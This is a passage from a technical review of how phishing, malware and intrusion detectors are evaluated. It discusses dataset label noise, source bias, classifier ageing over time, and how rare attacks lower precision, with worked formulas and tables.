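| Removed after manual inspection | 3,324 | 5,605 | 3,945 | 3,517 |
| Share removed in total | 65.5% | 35.6% | 43.8% | 14.6% |

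Bad pages can bias a classifier as well as add noise, because they are unevenly split between the two classes. In Crawling2024, 90% of the pages with an error title are labelled phishing, and in the Aljofey dataset 72% are. A model can raise its score by learning that "404 Not Found" means phishing. It would then flag broken links on legitimate sites and learn nothing useful from a large part of its phishing examples.

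Dalton and colleagues estimate that complete cleaning would leave only about 3,200 phishing pages in the Aljofey dataset and 8,400 in Crawling2024. These estimates are probably too low, because the researchers assume that the uninspected pages are as bad as the inspected ones. The annotator started with the largest groups of similar pages, where copies of the same error message collect. PhreshPhish lost fewer than 1% of its phishing pages in the audit, but it had already been through the same cleaning, so that figure is weak evidence about errors the procedure can't find.

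### One kit, many sites

Phishing pages also repeat because criminals sell or give away phishing kits, which are complete fake websites ready to upload. A hundred attackers can put the same fake bank login on a hundred domains. A random split then leaks copies of the page into both the training and test sets, as it does with near-identical flows from one run of an attack tool. Removing repeated URLs doesn't help, because the addresses all differ. *VisualPhishNet* (2019) found many duplicate screenshots in an older phishing collection, where the phishing pages were mostly sparse login forms and the legitimate pages were fuller.

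Usually nobody knows which kit a page came from, so Dalton and colleagues compared the pages directly and dropped any test page whose text was too similar to a training page. They also used only test pages newer than the training pages. Most of their models still had an average precision above 98% on this test set, where 46% of pages are phishing (the scores are much lower where phishing is rare). Copied kits and training on future data therefore can't fully explain the high scores. The training and test pages still share their sources, since the same feeds supply the phishing pages in both sets and the same browsing records supply most of the benign ones.

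In *PhiShark2026*, Çolhak, Demirkıran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove one such difference between the classes. Many phishing pages sit on free hosting services, which also host millions of harmless sites. If the benign pages come from a list of popular domains, hardly any of them will be on those services, and a classifier can use free hosting as a shortcut for identifying phishing. The researchers therefore chose benign pages from the same providers in roughly the same proportions, so that about 45% of each class is on free hosting. For these pages they also left out details such as the domain's age and the server's location, which describe the provider rather than the person who made the page.

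Their screening introduces a new difference, though, because they kept a benign page only if neither Google's Web Risk service nor their own URL scanner flagged it. This keeps phishing out of the benign class but also removes harmless pages that look like phishing to an automated detector. A new classifier would be most likely to raise false alarms on those pages, so its false-positive rate on this dataset will look better than it should.

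## How well do malware classifiers hold up as malware changes?

A malware classifier's main problem is that it ages, because new malware families (groups of programs that share code and behaviour) appear and old ones die out. It doesn't face a new network the way an intrusion detector does, since a malicious program is much the same file on every computer it reaches. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected more than a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025 and counted 1,380 families among the malicious ones. Only ten of those families appeared every year through 2024.

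The families that survive also change. Some of the ten, such as airpush, kept roughly the same features for years, while the features of umpay changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018. Malware authors also adapt to analysis tools. The Android trojan SoumniBot, for example, garbles its manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, to escape detection. Harmless apps change too, because new versions of Android add and retire the API functions that apps use to request operating system services.

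A random split hides all of this because it puts apps from every year into the training set, so the classifier has usually been trained on relatives of the malware in the test set.

### Testing in date order

Papers on Android malware were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99 when *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested three published detectors to see whether the problem was really solved. Drebin, which shares its name with a dataset, is a linear classifier that uses features such as permissions, API calls and network addresses. MaMaDroid is a random forest based on which functions call which others. The third is a neural network that uses Drebin's features. The test data were 129,728 apps from AndroZoo, dated from January 2014 to December 2016.

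Their framework, also called TESSERACT, sets three conditions. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. The share of malware in the test must be close to the share in the real world, which they set at 10% for Android. (Estimates ran from 6% to 18.8%, so the 10% is a reasonable convention and not a measurement.)

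The condition that malware and harmless apps have matching dates is the least obvious. If all the malware in a dataset dates from 2014 and all the harmless apps from 2016, a classifier could score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by checking for API functions that Android introduced in 2015.

The table shows F1 for two of the detectors. The percentages are the share of malware in both the training and test sets.

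| Choice of training and test apps | Drebin, 10% | Drebin, 90% | MaMaDroid, 10% | MaMaDroid, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different dates | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

When 10% of the test apps were malware, training on older apps and testing on newer ones lowered Drebin's F1 score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. With 90% malware, the same change lowered the scores almost not at all, leaving them at 0.94 and 0.96. Those scores don't show that the detectors still worked, because a program that flags every app would score 0.95 on such a test set. MaMaDroid's published score of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware.

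To sum up a detector's performance over time, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced the area under time, or AUT. It is the area under the curve of monthly scores, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × the sum, for k from 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2

Here f(k) is the score in month k, usually F1, and N is the number of months. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three successive months has an AUT of (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for the neural network, although MaMaDroid had the highest published score of the three.

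Most of the loss came from missed malware. MaMaDroid's precision, averaged over time in the same way, was still 0.77, but its recall was 0.20. Drebin's precision was 0.75 and its recall was 0.48. An operator who checked only the alarms would have noticed little, because about three in four were still correct.

Ordering samples by date is reliable only if the dates are accurate, and software can carry a false date. Pendlebury and colleagues compared the dates of 25,000 apps with the day each app first appeared on VirusTotal, and the two always matched.

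### Four years without an update

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), whose team overlaps with the first, published an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps and two more years of data. They trained Drebin and the neural network on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018 without retraining. In ten-fold cross-validation, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.85 and the neural network 0.84, but over the four test years their AUT was 0.50 and 0.49.

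| Months after training | Drebin, AUT | Neural network, AUT |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 13–24 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 25–36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 37–48 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

The quarterly scores are less orderly. Drebin held at 0.74 or 0.75 for nine months, then fell to 0.50 by the start of the second year. It fell to 0.31 at the start of the third year, rose to 0.55 in the summer of 2018 and dropped to 0.14 in the last three months. A model's score depends on how closely the malware circulating at the time resembles its training data, so it doesn't decline at a fixed rate.

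Part of the gap between 0.85 and 0.50 may come from training-set size rather than ageing. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trained on about 233,000 apps, while the date-ordered models trained on only the 58,000 or so from 2014. The smaller training set may explain some of the drop in the first quarter, but not the further decline, since the model stayed the same throughout.

The original study concluded that the neural network resisted ageing best. That was true for the first two years, but over four years the network did no better than Drebin. A single AUT can hide such a change, so Kan and colleagues now recommend also computing it over shorter windows.

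Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, object instead that AUT gives each period the same weight however few files it contains. Weighting by file count would keep a month with few files from dragging down the result. If the three months in the example above had 1,000, 1,000 and 100 files, it would raise the result from 0.70 to 0.79. But the number of files a research team collected in a month is a poor guide to how many files users encountered, so the weighted figure isn't obviously more realistic.

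### Twelve years of Android apps

Two newer datasets from the same laboratory cover a much longer period. Haque and colleagues built LAMDA from AndroZoo apps dated 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because AndroZoo had too few usable entries. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding out the last month of each year as a test set adjacent in time to the training data. The "near" test uses apps from 2016 and 2017, and the "far" test uses apps from 2018 to 2025.

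Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, used 858,859 apps from the same years and described each in three ways: static features from its manifest and code, its behaviour in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), and a graph of which functions call which. They trained on apps from 2013 alone, used 2014 as the adjacent test period, and kept the same near and far periods. The table gives LightGBM's F1 scores in percent.

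| Dataset and features | Adjacent | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, static | 97.5 | 59.5 | 47.2 |
| McNdroid, static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| McNdroid, sandbox behaviour | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| McNdroid, call graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| McNdroid, best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

The choice of model made little difference on LAMDA. All four models scored between 95 and 97.5 on the adjacent test and between 42 and 48 on the far one. The 97.5 is slightly too high because the model that classified apps from December 2013 had trained on apps from most of 2014. McNdroid's adjacent test avoids this problem, which may be one reason its score is lower.

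In McNdroid, sandbox features scored lower than static ones in every period, even though it seems plausible that an app's behaviour would age more slowly than its code. An app that steals text messages, for example, has to read them somehow. Combining the features gave the best scores in the far years, but Kamol and colleagues picked the best way of combining them separately for each period, so those scores don't come from a single detector. Agreement among the three views, measured by Fleiss' kappa, fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero by 2024. A kappa of 1 means the classifiers always agree, and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce.

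As in the TESSERACT tests, the models failed by missing malware. On LAMDA, LightGBM missed 1.7% of malicious apps in the adjacent test, 50.5% in the near years and 64.1% in the far years. Its false-positive rate fell over the same period, from 2.7% to 1.3%. Haque and colleagues think the rate fell because harmless apps behave more consistently over time, but Kamol and colleagues found that harmless apps had moved further than malware from their 2013 distribution. A simpler explanation is that these models label an app benign unless they detect signs of malware, much as the intrusion detectors labelled new kinds of attack as normal traffic.

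The decline isn't steady here either. On LAMDA, F1 fell sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019 to 2022 and fell again from 2023 to 2024. Kamol and colleagues note that results for the far years weren't always worse than for the near ones. On API Graph, an older dataset that Haque and colleagues tested with a similar design, LightGBM's F1 fell from 86.0 to 66.8 and then levelled off at 68.2.

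Changes in the share of malware may explain some of the dips on LAMDA. Haque and colleagues aimed for half malware in every year but couldn't find enough for 2017, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and F1 tends to fall when malware is scarce. The effect is probably modest. At the far-year recall and false-positive rate, F1 would be about 52% if half the apps were malicious and 45% if one in twenty were, a difference of seven points compared with an overall fall of fifty.

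On McNdroid's static features, LightGBM still ranked apps fairly well in the far years, but too few malicious ones passed the old threshold. Its ROC AUC was 98.4% in the adjacent test and 84.0% in the far years, while its F1 dropped to 35.7%. As with the anomaly detectors on the two CIC datasets, a new threshold could recover part of the loss but would cause more false alarms.

*Moirae* (2026) reports similar declines. Detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016 lost accuracy year after year, with one falling from 92.5% in 2017 to 61.5% in 2021, while the paper's proposed language-model agents stayed between roughly 87% and 92%. All these tests train the older models once and never update them. An antivirus company would retrain its models, so the results apply to detectors that are never updated, not to the products people use.

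### The store as a shortcut

Android datasets also have the problem that their harmless and malicious samples come from different sources, as in phishing datasets. When Arp and colleagues sampled AndroZoo at random, about 80% of the harmless apps came from Google Play, while the malicious ones came mainly from Chinese app markets. They found a similar imbalance in the Drebin dataset.

To see how much this matters, they built two datasets with the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. One also included 1,000 malicious apps from the Chinese markets Anzhi and AppChina, and the other included 1,000 from Google Play. They then trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset, once with Drebin's features and once with those of Opseqs, a detector that uses sequences of instructions in the code.

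| Measure | Drebin, Chinese-market malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese-market malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| MCC | 0.963 | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.695 |

Drebin's accuracy barely changed, but the share of malware it missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. Missed malware has little effect on accuracy because ten of every eleven apps are harmless.

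One of the five features that pointed most strongly to a harmless app was the web address play.google.com, so the classifier had apparently learned to recognize the store. That clue should be much less useful when all the apps come from the same store. The score may also have dropped because malware that gets into Google Play is better disguised than malware in other markets, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the higher score overstates how well the detector would protect someone who only uses Google Play.

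The same problem could affect the tests of ageing. The TESSERACT, LAMDA and McNdroid teams sampled AndroZoo by date and label, not by store. If the mix of stores changed between 2014 and 2018, some of the apparent ageing would come from the change of source. *Breaking Out from the Tesseract* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports striking differences in detector performance between two widely used Android datasets that cover the same period, so date can't be the only factor. Every study finds a large decline, so the direction of the effect is well established, but I'd treat any particular rate of decline as specific to one collection of apps.

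### Windows files change more slowly

Classifiers seem to hold up better over time on Windows malware than on Android malware. Kan and colleagues trained boosted trees on the first three months of 2017 in the older EMBER datasets and tested them on the following 21 months. The AUT was 0.80, compared with 0.61 for Drebin over 24 months on Android. They also trained a random forest on four weeks of PDF files from 2012, and its AUT over the next ten weeks was 0.97. They attribute the difference to the longer release cycle of Windows and the stable format of PDFs.

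The comparison isn't quite fair. About 37% of the Windows files were malicious, compared with 10% of the Android apps, and a larger share of malware raises F1 by itself. Ten weeks is also too short to say much about PDFs. The Windows score, on the other hand, fell mostly after January 2018, a period for which EMBER's creators deliberately included harder malware, so some of that fall isn't due to ageing.

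*AsmRAG* (2026) tested on Windows files from June 2023 to December 2024, split by date into four groups of equal size. A classifier based on EMBER features had an F1 of 0.948 on the oldest group and 0.905 on the newest, a loss of about four points in 18 months. The Android detectors in *TESSERACT* lost twenty or more over a similar time.

How well a detector holds up also depends on its features. Ponte and colleagues trained 30 Windows detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later, in four-month windows. The models built on EMBER's hand-designed features held up best, while most of the deep networks that read a file's raw bytes did well only right after deployment. Both kinds of model started with similar accuracy, so an ordinary test on fresh data wouldn't have shown which would hold up better.

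### EMBER2024: twelve good weeks and a hard set

The strongest evidence that a classifier can hold up for a while comes from EMBER2024. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on 2.6 million files from the 52 weeks ending on 21 September 2024, and tested it on 606,000 files that VirusTotal first received during the next 12 weeks. The files cover six formats, including Windows programs, Android apps and PDFs. ROC AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR AUC) were both 0.997.

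This doesn't contradict the Android results, because 12 weeks is a short time and Drebin's score was also flat for its first nine months. The dataset's makeup also helps, since a classifier can catch 34% of the malicious files by recognizing just twelve families. Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies only within each week, so a close variant of a file from the last training week could appear in the test a few days later. This isn't leakage, since a real detector would meet those variants too, but much of the score may reflect recognition of malware that was already circulating.

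They also built two harder tests, both using the harmless files from the ordinary test set. One adds 2,709 malicious files from 75 families missing from the training set. The other, the challenge set, adds 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected at first but that several detected at least 30 days later.

| Test | Malicious files | Harmless files | Share of malware | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
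|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 12 weeks | 303,000 | 303,000 | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| New families only | 2,709 | 303,000 | 0.9% | not reported | 0.899 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 303,000 | 2.0% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly gets worse on new families. But the PR AUC scores aren't directly comparable, because the share of malware differs. Some of the drop from 0.997 to 0.899 must come from that difference, and the table doesn't show how much. A score of 0.899 is quite good when fewer than one file in a hundred is malicious.

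Both the classifier and the antivirus products found the files in the challenge set hard to detect. The rarity of malware can't explain the classifier's low score, because malware was more than twice as common there as in the new-family test, where the score was far higher. The difficulty depends on the file format, with classifiers trained on a single format reaching a PR AUC of 0.85 for .NET programs and 0.24 for Android apps.

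The challenge set's files come from all 64 weeks and most are as old as the training data, so the set doesn't measure ageing. The low score shows that a classifier can fail badly on malware from the period it was trained on.

### What antivirus votes leave out

Like EMBER2024, the Android datasets take their labels from antivirus products. TESSERACT, LAMDA and McNdroid all treat an app as harmless if no product on VirusTotal flags it and as malicious if at least four do. They drop the apps in between, which made up about 13% of AndroZoo when Pendlebury and colleagues counted. Kan and colleagues required 40 detections to label a file malicious in their Windows test.

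This rule is reasonable, because an app that only one product flags may well be harmless, and wrong labels would spoil both training and testing. But the files on which antivirus products disagree are probably also harder for a classifier to label correctly. Suppose a detector catches 97% of the malware that many products recognize and 60% of the malware that only one or two do. If the second kind is 13% of all malware, the detector catches 92% in practice, but its published recall is 97%.

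The benign samples are too easy as well, because the test set excludes any legitimate program that even one antivirus product flags, and such programs are the most likely to cause false alarms. Malware that every product misses for months is labeled benign, so detecting it counts as a false positive.

Preparing the data can remove more files that are hard to classify. Haque and colleagues discarded apps that their tools couldn't unpack. Kamol and colleagues kept only apps for which static analysis, the sandbox and call-graph extraction all worked, which cut their collection from about 1.5 million to 858,859. Some of the discarded apps were surely corrupted, but malware such as SoumniBot interferes with this kind of analysis, so the filter may also remove some of the best-hidden malware before the test begins.

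Antivirus verdicts also take time to settle. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because earlier work had found that VirusTotal verdicts become stable after about a year. Joyce and colleagues queried each file again at least 90 days after it first appeared and used the newest scan for the label. Their test period lasted only 84 days, so a company that wanted equally settled labels for the last week of training files would have had to wait until the test period was almost over.

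Requiring training files to be older than test files doesn't remove all knowledge of the future, because the labels can still come from later. A deployed detector must use either older training data or fresher labels that contain more mistakes. For Windows, where the measured decline is a few points a year, waiting three months for more accurate labels may reduce performance only slightly. For Android the loss could be larger, since Drebin lost 12 points of F1 between its third and fourth quarters.

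## How many alarms are false when attacks are rare?

In many real settings, most alarms are false. Harmless items vastly outnumber attacks, so even a small error rate on them can produce more false alarms than true ones. The losses described so far arise because a detector meets attacks or harmless items unlike those it trained on, but this problem occurs even without such a change.

### The arithmetic

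Call the base rate b, the recall R and the false-positive rate F. Among N items, bN are attacks, and the detector flags RbN of them. It also flags F(1 − b)N of the harmless items. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms cancels N:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The table compares how a hypothetical phishing detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would perform on a balanced test of one million URLs and on a million URLs of which 1,000 are phishing.

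| | Balanced test | Phishing is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless URLs | 500,000 | 999,000 |
| Phishing caught | 495,000 | 990 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,990 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The model transfers perfectly here, since both error rates are the same in the two columns. Yet when phishing is rare, only about one alarm in eleven is real, and the accuracy figure doesn't show this.

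Better recall barely helps. Catching all 1,000 phishing URLs would raise precision from 9.0% to 9.1%. To reach a chosen precision p, the false-positive rate has to fall to

F = bR(1 − p) / ((1 − b)p)

For a precision of 50%, the false-positive rate F must be about 0.1%, or 990 false alarms among the 999,000 harmless URLs. For a precision of 90%, F must be about 0.011%, or 110 false alarms.

Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate F, but it also lowers the detection rate R. Both rates therefore have to come from the same detector, threshold and test set, as *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) argues. In the time-ordered test by Schvartzman and colleagues, URLNet caught 78.0% of malicious links at a false-positive rate of 1% and 52.1% at 0.1%. If one link in a thousand were malicious, moving to the stricter threshold would raise precision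 from 7% to 34% but lose a third of the detections.

Poor transfer lowers precision further by worsening the rates that go into the formula. It can also change which model is preferable. When Campos trained models on CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest beat XGBoost on F1 but flagged 11% of benign flows, compared with 0.1% for XGBoost. With one attack per thousand flows, the forest's precision would be 0.6% and XGBoost's roughly 20%.

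### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson (1999) brought the argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, holding that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit what a detector can do. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when judging evidence for it. A fuller version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), opens with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

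Axelsson then imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a couple of dozen users and 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even with perfect recall, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 means only about two in three alarms are real. With 70% recall, 58% of alarms are real.

At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%. Axelsson groups a day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, so this rate produces about 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones. One person might just have time to check them all, but Axelsson argues that nobody would keep doing so. He says designers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, not with the number of harmless events.

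By this standard, every anomaly detector in Axelsson's survey had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. A few other detectors came close to meeting it, including the best signature-based system in a large test sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. But Axelsson suspected that this test understated false-positive rates, because the testers had varied the attacks between training and testing but probably not the simulated background traffic.

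The two intrusions a day are an assumption, as Axelsson says, and so is the claim that operators tolerate at most about half of alarms being false. The conclusion doesn't depend much on either. Even with ten times as many intrusions, a detector with perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have a precision of about 17%.

### The same phishing detectors at six base rates

Dalton and colleagues measured the effect on real web pages. They kept the benign pages of their PhreshPhish benchmark fixed and varied the number of phishing pages they sampled, so the columns below differ only in how common phishing is. Because samples with the lowest phishing rates contain very few phishing pages, the researchers averaged over many samples, 586 of them when phishing made up 0.05% of pages.

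The table gives the precision of four models at the threshold where each catches 90% of phishing. A linear classifier and a small neural network use hand-made features and short fragments of the address and page. GTE is a pretrained text model that was trained further on the raw pages. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received instructions but no training examples.

| Phishing share of pages | Linear | Small neural network | GTE | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
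|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 89.6% | 90.5% | 97.5% | 93.5% |
| 5% | 59.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 78.6% |
| 1% | 21.9% | 23.4% | 54.3% | 41.5% |
| 0.5% | 12.2% | 13.2% | 37.4% | 26.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.05% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 3.9% |

When 24% of samples are attacks, the linear model and GTE differ by eight points in precision, and both look usable. At 0.05%, GTE's precision is six times as high. Their false-positive rates already differed in the top row, where the formula puts them at about 3.3% for the linear model and 0.7% for GTE.

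When phishing is common, real alarms far outnumber false ones. The linear model produces about 12 false alarms for every 100 real ones and GTE about 3, so their precision differs only a little, at about 89% and 97%. When phishing is very rare, nearly all alarms are false, and precision is close to bR/F, where b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. Halving F then almost doubles precision. At low base rates, two detectors with the same recall therefore differ in precision by roughly the ratio of their false-positive rates, even if they score similarly on a balanced test.

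The formula predicts a precision of about 6% for GTE at 0.05%, below the measured 8.9%. Averaging probably explains some of the gap, because a few draws that happen to have almost no false alarms can raise the mean precision.

At a stricter threshold, GTE caught 80.3% of phishing with 99.6% precision on the set that was 24% phishing, which implies a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. If phishing made up 0.05% of cases, precision would be about 28%. That is about three times the figure in the table, but recall is ten points lower.

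Gemini comes second in every row, but it has the lowest average precision, a measure that covers all thresholds, at every base rate. At a base rate of 0.05%, its average precision is 0.10, against 0.22 for the linear model and 0.61 for GTE. One likely reason is that a language model asked for a risk score gives many pages the same high number, so an operator can't pick out the few surest cases.

Ordinary pages would give slightly better scores, because Dalton and colleagues dropped some easily recognized phishing pages and added genuine pages from brands that phishers often imitate. They also attribute most of the strong results in the phishing literature to unrealistically high base rates. That explanation is reasonable for precision and F1, but recall and ROC AUC don't depend on the base rate, so high values of those need another explanation, such as the differences between data sources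 described earlier.

### Why the ROC curve hides the problem

R and F don't depend on the base rate, so the ROC curve is the same whether half the pages are phishing or one in two thousand. The part of the curve an operator needs is at the far left. In the worked example, precision rises from 9% to 90% as F falls from 1% to 0.011%, a range that takes up about one hundredth of the horizontal axis.

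The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is even less informative. A detector that ranks 1% of harmless items above every attack, and the rest below every attack, has an AUC of 0.99. If one item in a thousand is an attack, though, its precision cannot exceed about 9% at any threshold. Dalton and colleagues found AUCs close to 1 for most of their models at the 24% rate and left out ROC curves for the lower rates.

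A precision-recall curve shows the effect of rare attacks because precision depends on the base rate. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) illustrates this with 20 items and a weak classifier with 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate. If 10 of the items are positive, precision is 60%. If only 5 are, precision falls to 33%, while recall, false-positive rate and accuracy stay the same. Random guessing also scores lower, because its area under the precision-recall curve equals the base rate.

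McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common advice that the precision-recall area is always better when one class is rare. They show mathematically that both areas average the false-positive rate over thresholds set at each attack's score. The precision-recall area first divides each rate by the share of all items scoring above that threshold, so harmless items near the top of the ranking count most. Whether that weighting is right depends on how harmful missed attacks and false alarms are, not on how rare attacks are.

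This measure usually suits an alarm queue, since people work from the top and each false alarm takes time. It is less suitable for a first-stage filter that passes suspicious items to a slower automatic check, because an attack the filter misses never reaches that check. McDermott and colleagues also prove that the measure can favour groups in which positives are more common. A security company that used it to choose one model for all its customers might choose the one that works best for the most heavily attacked customers.

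Researchers can misread their results even with better curves. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 machine-learning papers from top security conferences and found unsuitable performance measures in a third of them. In 10%, the researchers committed the base-rate fallacy by overlooking how rare attacks are when they interpreted their results.

### Mail, browsers and networks

The base rate differs from one detector to another. Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, classified 5.6% of the messages it analysed in 2025 as malicious. *Browse safely with real-time protection on Chrome* (Li and Bawa, 2024) reports that Google's Safe Browsing, which warns users about dangerous sites and files, assessed more than 10 billion URLs and files a day and showed more than 3 million warnings, a rate of about 0.03%. The difference makes sense, because attackers can send mail to millions of people at almost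 no cost, while people spend most of their browsing time on sites they know.

The next table applies the formula to these rates, to Axelsson's imagined site and to the CIC-IDS2017 benchmark, with a recall of 99% throughout.

| Setting | Base rate | Precision if F = 1% | If F = 0.1% | If F = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017 | 20% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| Cloudflare's mail filter | 5.6% | 85% | 98% | 99.8% |
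| Google Safe Browsing | 0.03% | 3% | 23% | 75% |
| Axelsson's site | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |

A false-positive rate that is tolerable in a mail filter would be unworkable in a browser. If Safe Browsing had a false-positive rate of 1%, it would show about 100 million false warnings a day. It actually shows about 3 million warnings a day in total, so its false-positive rate can't be much above 0.03%. The standard protection mode achieves this by checking addresses against a list of known bad sites, so it isn't evidence that a classifier alone could do the same.

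The mail and browser rates are the shares of items that a detector flagged, which are not quite the same as the shares that were attacks. For example, Cloudflare's malicious share jumped in October 2025, which the company attributed to an improved classifier. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion phishing emails in three months, but this count must be divided by all the mail scanned to give a base rate.

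The base rate also depends on earlier filtering. Cloudflare's *From .com to .beauty* (2024) notes that its filter typically receives mail after other providers have removed some of the bad messages. The filter classified about 3% of messages as malicious in 2023, and an average of 8% in the first week of 2024. A filter in this position receives fewer attacks, and those that remain are probably harder to detect.

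Removing harmless items first has the opposite effect, but it helps less than the higher base rate suggests. Suppose a list of popular sites clears 900,000 of the 999,000 harmless URLs in the worked example. Phishing then makes up 1% of what remains. If the classifier's false alarms were spread evenly across the harmless URLs, about 990 would be left and precision would rise to 50%. If the classifier never flagged popular sites, all 9,990 false alarms would remain and precision would still be 9%, because the false-positive rate on the remaining URLs would rise to 10% and cancel the gain from the higher base rate.

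Checking only where attacks are more likely can help. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), on fraud with faked voices and video, suggests checking only at high-value moments, such as a request for a large transfer. By its figures, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, it must interrupt a tenth as many harmless interactions to keep about the same precision.

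The base rate of attacks varies widely between networks. BetaNews' *Cloudflare report shows how AI bots, encryption, and growing attacks* reports that Cloudflare blocked or otherwise mitigated 6.2% of traffic in 2025, including traffic that its customers' own rules stopped. Cloudflare protects public websites, which attract many junk requests. A sensor inside an office would mostly record ordinary work traffic.

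### Packets, flows, computers or days

The base rate depends on what counts as one item, because a flooding attack can fill millions of records and a break-in only a few. Suppose an office has 500 computers and 5 million flows a day, with an average of 100 packets per flow. Once every ten days, an attacker targets one computer and produces 500 short flows of 20 packets each.

| Unit | Attacks in ten days | Total in ten days | Base rate |
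|---|---|---|---|
| Packet | 10,000 | 5 billion | 0.0002% |
| Flow | 500 | 50 million | 0.001% |
| Computer on one day | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Day | 1 | 10 | 10% |

Counting by computer or by day makes attacks look much less rare, but it also raises the false-positive rate. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign flows, it raises 5,000 false alarms a day, or ten per computer. If these are spread randomly across the computers, almost every computer has at least one false alarm every day. The false-positive rate per computer is then close to 100%, so an alarm on a computer is almost no evidence of an attack.

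The operator could instead raise an alarm only when a computer has more than 50 flagged flows in a day. Random errors would almost never reach that number on one computer, while an attack of 500 flows easily would if the detector caught most of them. But real errors aren't random, and a nightly backup that resembles data theft might produce all 5,000 false alarms from one computer. A single source is easier to investigate and silence, but until then it would set off the alarm every night.

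Recall is ambiguous in the same way. A detector that flags 20% of attack flows might flag a fifth of the flows in every attack, and so detect every attack, or it might flag all the flows in one attack out of five and miss the other four. Per-flow recall can't distinguish these cases, and the second is a real possibility because flows from one attack tool are nearly identical.

Axelsson called the question of what to count the unit of analysis problem and admitted to skirting it by fixing the unit at ten audit records. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* counts users instead and starts from the small proportion who are hackers. It proposes policies based on waiting times, so that an operator doesn't have to act on every alarm. Microsoft (2026) compares mail filters by the serious threats they miss per 1,000 users, which can't be converted into recall without knowing how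 many threats arrived.

The number of false alarms per day avoids some of this confusion, because it measures the work a detector creates. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) calculates it for industrial networks by multiplying the false-positive rate by the share of traffic that is benign and the number of decisions per second, using the 340 flows per second measured on its testbed. One of its models, a recurrent neural network, was 99.56% accurate on the CIC-DDoS2019 dataset, with a false-positive rate of 0.56%. On a network with almost no attacks, the model would raise about two false alerts a second, or 165,000 a day.

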